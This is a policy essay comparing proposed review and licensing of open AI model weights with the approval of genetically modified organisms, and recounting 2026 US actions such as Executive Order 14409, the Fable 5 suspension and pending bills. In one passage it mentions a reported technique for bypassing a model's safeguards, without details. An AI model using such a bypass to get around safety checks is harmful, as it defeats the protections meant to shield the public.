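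A panel's decision can depend on its members' fields. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Both concluded that AI could not yet carry out a biological attack without human expertise. But the National Academies mainly studied specialised tools for designing proteins and was less alarmed, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Two panels, each drawn from only one of these groups, might have reached different decisions about the same model.

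### State reviewers and liability

Some American states have considered using private reviewers instead of a single panel. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar option, a regulatory market, in which companies buy oversight from government-licensed supervisors.

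Certification under that version of SB 813 was voluntary, so a developer could publish its weights without it. The bill could still have influenced the decision by changing what the developer stood to lose. In example A, the developer expected to bear $50 million of the harm. If a certificate removed that cost, the developer's profit from the harmful release would rise from $150 million to $200 million. The public would then rely on the reviewer to refuse the certificate, and a developer that could choose among reviewers might look for a lenient one.

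California's AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed registering auditors with the state and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The register could help a panel find qualified staff and exclude bad ones, but AB 1405 did not make an audit a condition of releasing a model. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for outside reviewers. In any state, a reviewer can stop a model's weights from being released only if the law requires the review to finish before the upload and forbids the upload after a bad result.

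Members of a panel that could forbid a release would have a strong reason to refuse everything if they could be sued over an attack made with a model they had approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by how it was made, given what people knew at the time, rather than by how it turned out. Someone would be held responsible for ignoring a warning without giving a written reason, but not for a bad outcome after weighing the evidence properly.

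The developer should not automatically get the same protection. The Institute for Security and Technology favours keeping companies liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for those that pass a review. A developer that knew of a danger and hid it from the panel would still have to pay, which gives it a reason to disclose dangers the panel did not think to ask about.

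## What can be learned from the approval of genetically modified organisms?

Most of the expert panels proposed for AI have not been set up, but governments have been deciding since the 1980s whether people may release genetically modified organisms (GMOs). They face a similar problem, because a modified plant or bacterium can reproduce, cross a border and become impossible to collect again. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), the main EU law on such releases, states in its preamble that the effects "may be irreversible". Under the directive, nobody may release a GMO without consent. Giving an organism away counts as placing it on the market, just as selling it does, and a similar definition in an AI law would cover weights that anyone can download for free.

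### How the EU approves a release

The directive follows a "step by step" principle. A developer starts in a closed laboratory or greenhouse and may reduce containment and increase the scale only if the results so far indicate that the next step is safe.

To plant a field trial, the developer applies to the authority of the country where the trial will take place and submits its own risk assessment. The authority normally has 90 days to answer. Other countries can comment, but the host country decides.

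To sell the organism, the developer again applies to one national authority, but this time the consent covers the whole EU, so the other countries also take part in the decision. The table gives the time limits that apply when the authority's report is favourable.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Write an assessment report | The authority that received the application | 90 days |
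| Circulate the report | The European Commission, the EU's executive | 30 days |
| Raise objections | Other countries and the Commission | 60 days after circulation |
| Settle the objections | The same parties | 105 days after circulation |
| Decide, if an objection remains | The Commission, with a committee of national governments | 120 days |
| Issue the written consent | The authority that received the application | 30 days |

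If nobody objects, the authority consents without a decision at EU level. If its own report is negative, it must reject the application. The developer may then apply to another country's authority, much as an AI company might look for a lenient reviewer, but a favourable report from that authority would still go to every other government.

A contested application should therefore take at most 375 days, not counting the time officials spend waiting for the developer to answer questions or the up to 90 days they may spend waiting for scientific advice.

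The European Union limits a first consent to sell a genetically modified organism to ten years. The consent identifies the organism by a unique code and can restrict where and how people use it. The developer must label the product, supply samples on request and monitor its effects. If the developer learns of a new danger, it must act immediately and tell the authority. A national government with new evidence of risk can suspend sales in its territory while the EU reviews the case.

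### Scientists assess the risk and politicians decide

GMOs for food and feed have a separate procedure, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework*. Under a 2003 law, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU scientific agency, assesses each product and aims to give its opinion within six months. EFSA cannot approve products itself, so the Commission drafts a decision and national governments vote on it. Adopting or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, currently at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

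The governments rarely reach a qualified majority for or against approval, even after a second vote in an appeal committee. The decision then returns to the Commission, which has regularly approved imports that EFSA considered safe but has been much more reluctant to approve crops for planting. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When governments voted in February 2014, 19 of 28 opposed the maize and only five supported it, but the opponents did not represent enough people to reject it. The Commission then left the application undecided for years.

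Separating assessment from decision is meant to let scientists report an inconvenient risk, or the absence of one, without having to defend the political consequences. It also lets the public see when a government disagrees with the experts. In the EU this worked badly at first because a government could block an approved crop only by claiming new evidence of danger, so governments that opposed GMOs for other reasons had to present their objections as scientific.

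Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the planting of an approved genetically modified crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or the effect on rural incomes, as long as the ban doesn't contradict the EU's environmental risk assessment. Seventeen countries and parts of two others soon used this opt-out. It applies only to cultivation, so approved GM products can still be imported. A country could hardly opt out of open weights in the same way, because its residents could download a model published in another country.

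### A moratorium without a law

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new GMOs, although its approval law remained in force. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and traceability. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003.

A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium on approvals, which caused undue delay in completing its own approval procedure. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined, and also ruled that six governments had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. It did not decide whether GMOs were safe, and it did not object to requiring prior approval in itself.

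An authority over open weights could cause the same kind of delay without ever refusing a model. The directive's time limits did not prevent such delays because nothing happened automatically when one was missed, and the product stayed off the market. A developer can sue over the delay, as Pioneer did, but it took the company 12 years to get a ruling on its maize.

### New rules for gene-edited plants

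The 2001 law predates techniques that let breeders make small, targeted changes to a plant's own genes. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covered plants made with these techniques, even when breeders had added no foreign DNA. The Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and lawmakers adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then these plants remain under the old GMO rules, and the Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for applicants.

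The regulation creates two categories of plants. According to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, category 1 contains plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once national authorities verify that a plant belongs in category 1, growers can treat it much like a conventional crop. Plants with more extensive changes belong to category 2 and still need consent. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* adds that countries may still restrict or ban growing category 2 plants, and that the rules also cover imports.

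Category 1 resembles the comparison with existing models that Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI used to justify their open releases. But the baseline for open models rises with each release, unlike the fairly stable baseline that conventional breeding provides.

The history of these rules also shows the risk of writing technical definitions into law. The replacement will apply ten years after the court's ruling. An AI law that defined dangerous models by their size or the computing used to train them could become outdated much faster.

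### The American frost bacteria

The United States has no single law on GMOs. Since 1986, three agencies have regulated them according to the type of product. The Department of Agriculture handles risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food and drugs. An organism may therefore need approval from several agencies, or from none if it falls outside all their definitions.

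This arrangement followed a dispute over the first planned release of genetically engineered organisms. Certain bacteria help frost form on leaves. Two scientists at the University of California, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, had altered these bacteria to stop them from doing this, and hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect crops. In September 1982 they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, for permission to spray them on potatoes, tomatoes and beans.

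NIH had an advisory committee like those people now propose for AI. Scientists asked it to approve the release of a genetically modified organism at six sites. Members questioned the number of sites, the lack of information and the possible effect on rainfall, then voted 7 to 5 in favour, with two abstentions. The NIH director postponed the decision. The scientists cut the plan to one site, the committee approved it 19 to 0, and the director gave permission in June 1983.

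Environmental groups sued, and a court stopped the experiment a week before it was due to begin. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). The judges found that the committee had dealt with the main danger, that the bacteria might spread, in a single sentence of its minutes, which a reviewer had taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. The sentence covered how many living cells would travel (only a few) but not what those cells might do when they arrived.

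The judges required NIH to properly consider the experiment's possible dangers before approving it, but did not find that it was dangerous. They also lifted a broader ban that would have stopped NIH from approving any other release. A court can review a decision this way without technical expertise of its own, because it only has to check whether the agency examined an obvious risk and explained its conclusion. It would be harder to hold a private company to the same standard. The law the D.C. Circuit applied requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and it does not bind a company that decides alone to publish weights.

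NIH's rules also covered only institutions that accepted its money for this type of research, so a privately funded company did not have to follow them. Advanced Genetic Sciences, which had its own version of the frost bacteria, obtained a permit from the EPA instead. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a court upheld that permit in March 1986. It then emerged that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its building without permission. The EPA suspended the permit and fined the company. Researchers sprayed the bacteria on a California field in April 1987, four and a half years after the original application.

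### Mosquitoes and a local vote

Local people had a say in a later American case. The British company Oxitec breeds male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their female offspring before they mature. Only females bite, so releasing enough of these males should reduce the number of mosquitoes that spread diseases such as dengue.

In August 2016 the FDA cleared the way for a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes at Key Haven, a community in the Florida Keys. In two non-binding referendums that November, about 58% of voters in the surrounding county supported a trial, but about 65% of those in Key Haven opposed it. The local mosquito control district looked for another site. Responsibility for regulating the mosquitoes then moved from the FDA to the EPA, which permitted a trial of a newer version in May 2020. Florida's government also approved the trial, and the district's elected board voted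 4 to 1 in favour that August. Releases began in spring 2021.

The EPA assessed the danger, the elected board decided whether its district would accept it, and either could have stopped the trial. The local vote was meaningful because the mosquitoes fly only short distances, so the people who voted were roughly those the trial would affect. With open weights, the people affected would not be confined to one district.

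### What approval costs

The economists Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler calculated in 2017 that the EU took an average of 1,763 days, almost five years, to approve a GM crop between 1996 and 2015. Under the directive, approval should take about a year. In the United States the average from 1998 to 2015 was 2,467 days, but this includes years of field trials that the European figure leaves out, so American officials were not necessarily slower.

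In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall asked six large seed companies what it cost to bring a new GM trait to market. On average it cost $136 million, including about $35 million to meet regulatory requirements, and took 13 years. An industry trade association commissioned the survey and had an interest in making regulation look expensive. Large companies also tend to seek approval in many countries at once, which a smaller developer might not need to do.

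Even so, a fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. A university that has developed a disease-resistant vegetable for a small market may never earn back the cost of approval. Small developers do sometimes get approval. Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a small Canadian company, asked the US Department of Agriculture in 2010 to approve an apple that doesn't turn brown when cut. The department approved it in 2015, but the company had to stay in business for those five years without selling the apple.

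Many developers of open models are small companies or university groups, and a similar process would probably drive most of them out. An authority could limit the damage by reviewing only the most capable models, as several of the proposed panels would, and by paying for the tests itself. The five-year delay would be a problem even for the largest companies, because it is about 19 times as long as the 93-day gap between the best open and closed models.

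### Which parts could work for AI

AI developers can borrow the step-by-step principle, and Thinking Machines Lab's stages of access already resemble it. But Thinking Machines Lab itself decides what evidence it needs before moving to the next stage and whether it has that evidence. For GMOs, the law sets the evidence required, and an outside authority judges whether the developer has it.

Companies pay for most of the studies of their own genetically modified products, so they could be tempted to submit only the favourable ones. The EU has partly addressed this problem. Since March 2021 companies have had to notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application, before they know the result. If the study is then missing from the application, EFSA can ask why. The same rule for AI would require developers to register a test before running it, such as a test of whether fine-tuning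 makes a model more useful to bioweapon makers. AI developers test their models constantly, so registration would have to be limited to the formal tests on which a release depends.

Separating risk assessment from decision-making would also suit AI, although the tiers Özcan and colleagues propose would leave both the tests and the thresholds largely to specialists. Estimating how much a model would help an attacker is a technical task, but deciding how much extra risk the public should accept in exchange for cheaper software and freer research is not. Under the European approach, elected officials would have to take responsibility for that decision. The EU's experience suggests that they would also need a deadline, with a consequence for missing it, because they may prefer not to vote.

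Traceability is harder to apply to model weights. The EU gives each approved GMO a code and requires businesses to pass information about it along the supply chain, and laboratory tests can often identify the inserted DNA in a plant's descendants. In 1998, American regulators approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed but not for people, and in 2000 it turned up in taco shells. Regulators relied on such tests to find the maize, companies recalled more than 300 food products, and within several years StarLink had almost vanished from the food supply.

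*AI Model Registries* (2024) argues that governments would need to know which models have open components, and to what extent, before designing and enforcing rules for them. A registry could record this, along with a digital fingerprint of each set of weights. But fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, and a user who runs the altered version on a private computer does not have to tell anyone. A registry would therefore be more useful for checking what a developer released than for tracking where the model went.

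### Where the comparison breaks down

A genetically modified crop spreads over growing seasons and only where the soil and climate suit it. The EU's rules cover imports because officials can inspect shipments of seed at ports. Thousands of people in different countries can download a model's weights within hours of their release, and no copy passes through customs. The EU can also order a company to stop selling an organism when its ten-year consent expires. An expiry date on weights would bind the developer and law-abiding companies, but it would not remove the copies others had already made.

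Genetically modified plants and open model weights also differ in the source of harm. Scientists assess a plant by studying whether it is toxic, whether it crosses with wild relatives and how it affects insects. The main danger from open weights is deliberate misuse by people, who, unlike plants, can change their behaviour to get around whatever safeguards the assessors have approved. Past field data are therefore less useful for predicting harm from open weights, since a year without an attack may mean only that nobody competent has tried yet.

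Most importantly, nobody can run a field trial of published weights. A trial plot gives useful evidence because researchers grow the same organism in the kind of environment where farmers will later grow it, but on a small area they can watch and clear afterwards. An AI developer has two imperfect substitutes. It can offer the model as a hosted service, where real users try it but the developer's safeguards and monitoring remain in place. Or it can give testers the full weights on secure machines, which lets them remove the safeguards but leaves out the millions of people who might think of something the testers did not. Only publication gives the whole public unrestricted access, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights after that.

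Oxitec made its release easier to reverse by inserting a gene that kills females. The gene should gradually disappear from the wild population after the company stops releasing males. AI developers have no reliable equivalent. A company could write an expiry date into the software that runs its model, but anyone with the weights could run them with different software.

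## Why did the United States decide to review closed models but not open ones?

The US government has never required permission to publish an AI model's weights, though it did require scientists to get permission before spraying altered frost bacteria on a field. It considered restrictions in 2024, when President Biden had the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, study openly available weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them yet, and to keep the option of restricting some later.

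NTIA thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would also have cut off research that could help settle the question. NTIA instead recommended that officials choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses in advance. The stricter responses included allowing only hosted access or requiring a licence before release.

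NTIA also recommended testing the most advanced closed models, partly because their abilities indicate what open models will be able to do later. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before any open model has that ability. It also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their weights became public, and to publish the results where possible.

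The government followed this advice only in part. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* recounts. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order that led to NTIA's study, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left the decision to publish weights to developers. NTIA had also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to AI risks, and this was still a problem when the time left to prepare had shrunk to a few months.

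### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws in software. The government responded by seeking earlier access to such models. In early May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The main change was a shorter period of government access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order up to 30, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*,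 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, sets up a review for one danger, cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The public may have to wait longer, since the 30 days end when the partners get the model. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and it does not cover chemical and biological weapons, the danger Meta cited when it kept the first Muse Spark closed.

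The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for publishing or releasing a model. But this applies only to that section, and agencies keep their existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

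The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. The government has not published the directive, so outsiders cannot compare its reasons with Anthropic's account. According to Just Security, the legal basis was probably a 2018 export-control law that lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often used such letters for chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

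Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic restored access the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also promised the government expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities.

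The directive worked because Anthropic hosted both models. If Anthropic had already published the weights, Commerce could have ordered it to stop distributing them, but people abroad would have kept their copies.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. Instead, it gave access to a small group of partners at the government's request. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted the partners, which would amount to the government approving access customer by customer.

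On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. OpenAI could follow the request because a hosted service can start with a few customers and add more later. A developer can't release weights publicly for a two-week trial, because people can keep the copies they download.

### Which models the August framework covers

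The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with company staff the next day but did not publish it. Anonymous accounts of those discussions are the only public information about how the framework treats open models.

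The first reports seemed to disagree about which countries' open models were exempt. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework exempted American ones. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, described an exemption for Chinese ones. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) did not distinguish between countries.

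According to Ramkumar, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, so it excludes every open model, whoever made it. The Taiwanese news site udn's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* likewise describes a general exemption for open weights that also applies to Chinese companies.

| Type of model | Covered by the framework? | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| American, closed, state-of-the-art cyber abilities | Yes, but taking part is voluntary | Ramkumar |
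| American, closed, weaker cyber abilities | No | Ramkumar |
| American, open | No | Ramkumar; Dahlkamp and colleagues |
| Chinese, open | No | The Straits Times; Dahlkamp and colleagues |

The exemption affects American developers more than Chinese ones. A Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer its unpublished model to the NSA, and once the weights are public, CAISI can test them without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2.

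The reports leave unclear how the exemption would apply to a model that is hosted first and released later. Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.2 before it published a version of the weights. If a company did the same with a model that met the NSA's threshold, officials might review the hosted service but not the later release. The exemption may also be temporary. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites people familiar with the plan who said that exempt open models might face review later if their abilities advanced sharply.

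### From August to December

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Neither the White House Accord of late September nor the deadlines that followed on 3 December deal with government review of open models.

CAISI lost some of its independence. In June the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A November Associated Press report, published by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, says that officials had recently asked the centre, now renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that being closer to the president will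 bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Extending the review to open models would require much more testing than the centre can easily do.

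### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

Under the framework, a company may legally refuse the review and release its model, whereas a licensing law would make release illegal until the government approved it. But executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if somebody raised a safety concern afterwards. After the Fable directive, every company knew that Commerce could cut off customers' access to a hosted model overnight.

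The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the Fable directive was an implicit threat to other developers and that OpenAI took notice. OpenAI's limited launch came two weeks after the directive. That timing fits the explanation but does not prove it, since OpenAI described its decision to limit the launch as part of its continuing work with the government.

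The think tank also accuses the administration of punishing companies that do not comply. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Commerce issued the directive even though Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. GPT-5.6 is better evidence of licensing in practice, because OpenAI had a launch ready, changed it at the government's request and waited for approval before opening the model to everyone.

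Officials reject the comparison with licensing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The administration also had a legal reason to keep the scheme voluntary. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute.

This informal pressure is weaker on a company that publishes weights. The framework does not call for the company to submit the model, and once the files are public, Commerce has no service to suspend. The government could still threaten the company's other products.

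### What secrecy does to accountability

The government has a good reason to keep its cyber benchmark secret, because a detailed test could teach attackers something and developers who knew the questions could prepare a model for them. But the order classified only the benchmarking process and the threshold, so this does not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

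A company that was not invited to the August meeting cannot easily tell whether its next model would be covered. Ramkumar reported that even companies that attended may disagree with the White House about what counts as state-of-the-art. The order gives companies no right to sue if the government treats them unfairly. A company could try to challenge a later measure, such as an export directive, under another law, but it would struggle to show that officials had broken their own rules when none have been published.

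Outsiders cannot check for favouritism either, because they have no criteria by which to recognise it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives early access to one political party but not the other, or that delays a model to help a rival in which the president's family has invested. It was also unclear whether any allied governments could become trusted partners with early access, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

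Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, open or closed. Two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address parts of the problem. Requiring disclosure and court review of restrictions would not necessarily make officials explain an exemption, though, because an exemption is not a restriction.

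### The case for exempting open models

The framework is secret, so the administration has not had to defend the exemption in public, and outsiders can only infer its reasons. Competition with China is probably one of them. Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and the July release of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had shaken investors' confidence in the American lead. The best American open models already trail the best Chinese ones, and a review of up to 30 days could put them further behind rivals that publish as soon as they are ready.

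But Stratfor makes a similar argument about closed models, warning that American restrictions could give Chinese developers a victory. The administration accepted that risk, perhaps because it judged that American companies could withstand a delay in closed models, where they lead, but not in open ones, where they trail.

Cost may be another reason. Open models are often cheaper to use, and many of their developers are too small to employ lawyers and security staff for a classified review. But this is a better argument for exempting small developers, or models with modest abilities, than for exempting all open models. The framework already excludes models without state-of-the-art cyber abilities, so most small developers would never have to take part.

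Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and other technology leaders argue that open-weight models improve security. Researchers can inspect the weights, and people who defend computer systems can keep using a downloaded model if the developer withdraws its service. Defenders could not do this when the Fable directive cut off their access along with everyone else's.

These are good reasons to have open models, but weaker reasons to exempt them from review. Researchers could inspect a model just as thoroughly if its weights came out 30 days later. Open weights also don't make a model as transparent as open-source software. A programmer can find a bug by reading source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

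NTIA's 2024 advice offers a better reason to review closed models first. As long as open models trail closed ones, testing the leading closed models gives the government a few months' warning of what open ones will be able to do. The warning helps only if officials act on it, for instance by helping companies fix vulnerable software. This reasoning no longer holds once an open model matches the leading closed ones. NTIA itself also wanted some models tested before their weights became public.

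### The case against the exemption

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and proprietary models, The Straits Times reported. The case for including open models is that they can have the same dangerous abilities with fewer controls. If a hosted model meets the NSA's threshold and an open model matches it three months later, officials can examine only the hosted one, for up to 30 days, even though a mistaken release of the open one can't be undone.

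Both government interventions in June also depended on hosting, so review before publication is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that regulators should consider both what a model can do and how its developer plans to release it, including whether the developer will publish the weights.

Reviewing open models only after a leap in their abilities is a partial answer. Because the review is voluntary, officials can examine the model that makes the leap before its release only if the developer reports it. If they discover the leap by testing the published weights, they can include the next model in the review, but the one that made the leap will already be in circulation.

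Supporters of the exemption can reply that reviewing American open models would not stop Chinese developers from publishing equivalent ones. This is a strong objection to blocking a release, as Buytaert argues, but a weaker one to a short review. Early access under the executive order is meant partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. Thirty days' notice of an open model would give defenders time to fix some of the flaws it could exploit, such as those that GLM-5.3 attacked in Firefox.

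### Who gains from each position

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn money from hosted access and would benefit if a review slowed their cheaper open competitors. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models and publishes its own, the Nemotron series, so it gains when open models spread. Huang met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meeting, and Nvidia staff took part in the meeting, according to Axios. This shows that Nvidia had access to the officials responsible, but not that it persuaded them to adopt the exemption.

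Anthropic's position is not purely self-serving, because a mandatory review would also apply to its own models. Even while protesting the Fable directive, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. Still, a company of Anthropic's size could afford a review more easily than a small open-model developer.

OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it sells hosted access but has also released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, it favours having CAISI test models but not giving it a veto, an arrangement that would give the government less authority than Anthropic wants.

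Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The Straits Times reports that the new regulator would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. If it reviewed open models, its independence would depend partly on how many seats went to companies that compete with those models.

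## Could a US agency lawfully require a licence to publish weights?

The government's review of closed models is voluntary, and no US agency clearly has the power to require a licence to publish weights. Congress could probably grant that power, but the courts have never decided how far the First Amendment's protection of speech would limit it.

### What a licensing body would do

A licensing agency decides which models need permission, receives applications, tests the models, approves or refuses them, sets conditions and handles appeals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill deals with some of these steps and counts open-source release as deployment, so it would cover open weights.

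| Step | What a licensing law must settle | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Define covered models | Which models need permission | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Receive an application | What the developer must hand over | Code, training data, weights and other details, on request |
| Test | Who tests, and for how long | The Energy Department, partly in secret, with no time limit |
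| Decide | What counts as a pass | No pass mark |
| Attach conditions | Which safeguards the agency may require | Recommendations only |
| Hear appeals | Who can overturn a refusal, and how fast | No procedure |

The bill bars developers from deploying a covered system unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and supply the material the department requests. A developer that does both may publish its weights even if the tests go badly. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, welcomes the bill and describes it as a disclosure requirement. The bill therefore falls short of requiring a licence, though officials could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material.

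The bill could still lead to a licence. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced models.

The minimum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation. This suits a hosted service, which the developer can switch off, but the bill doesn't specify when a violation ends once the weights are public. If it ends with the upload, the developer might owe only $1 million. If it continues for as long as copies circulate, minimum fines would take 150 days to equal the $150 million that the developer in example A gained from a harmful release.

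### Stronger powers in the bills of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to requiring a true licence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and approval before deploying them. This requirement would presumably cover publishing weights. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect the models, and some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. But the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence and halt some AI development, so members of Congress who want only a licence for weights might vote against it.

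Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a narrower power. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The draft would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. It might miss most open models unless the final text set a lower threshold. The negotiators had not published a text, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that the talks had stalled.

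The FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would create an emergency power instead of a licence. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To stop a developer from uploading weights, the secretary would have to learn of the danger beforehand.

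Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded, so the bill could, depending on its wording, outlaw open releases without mentioning them.

### Prospects in the new Congress

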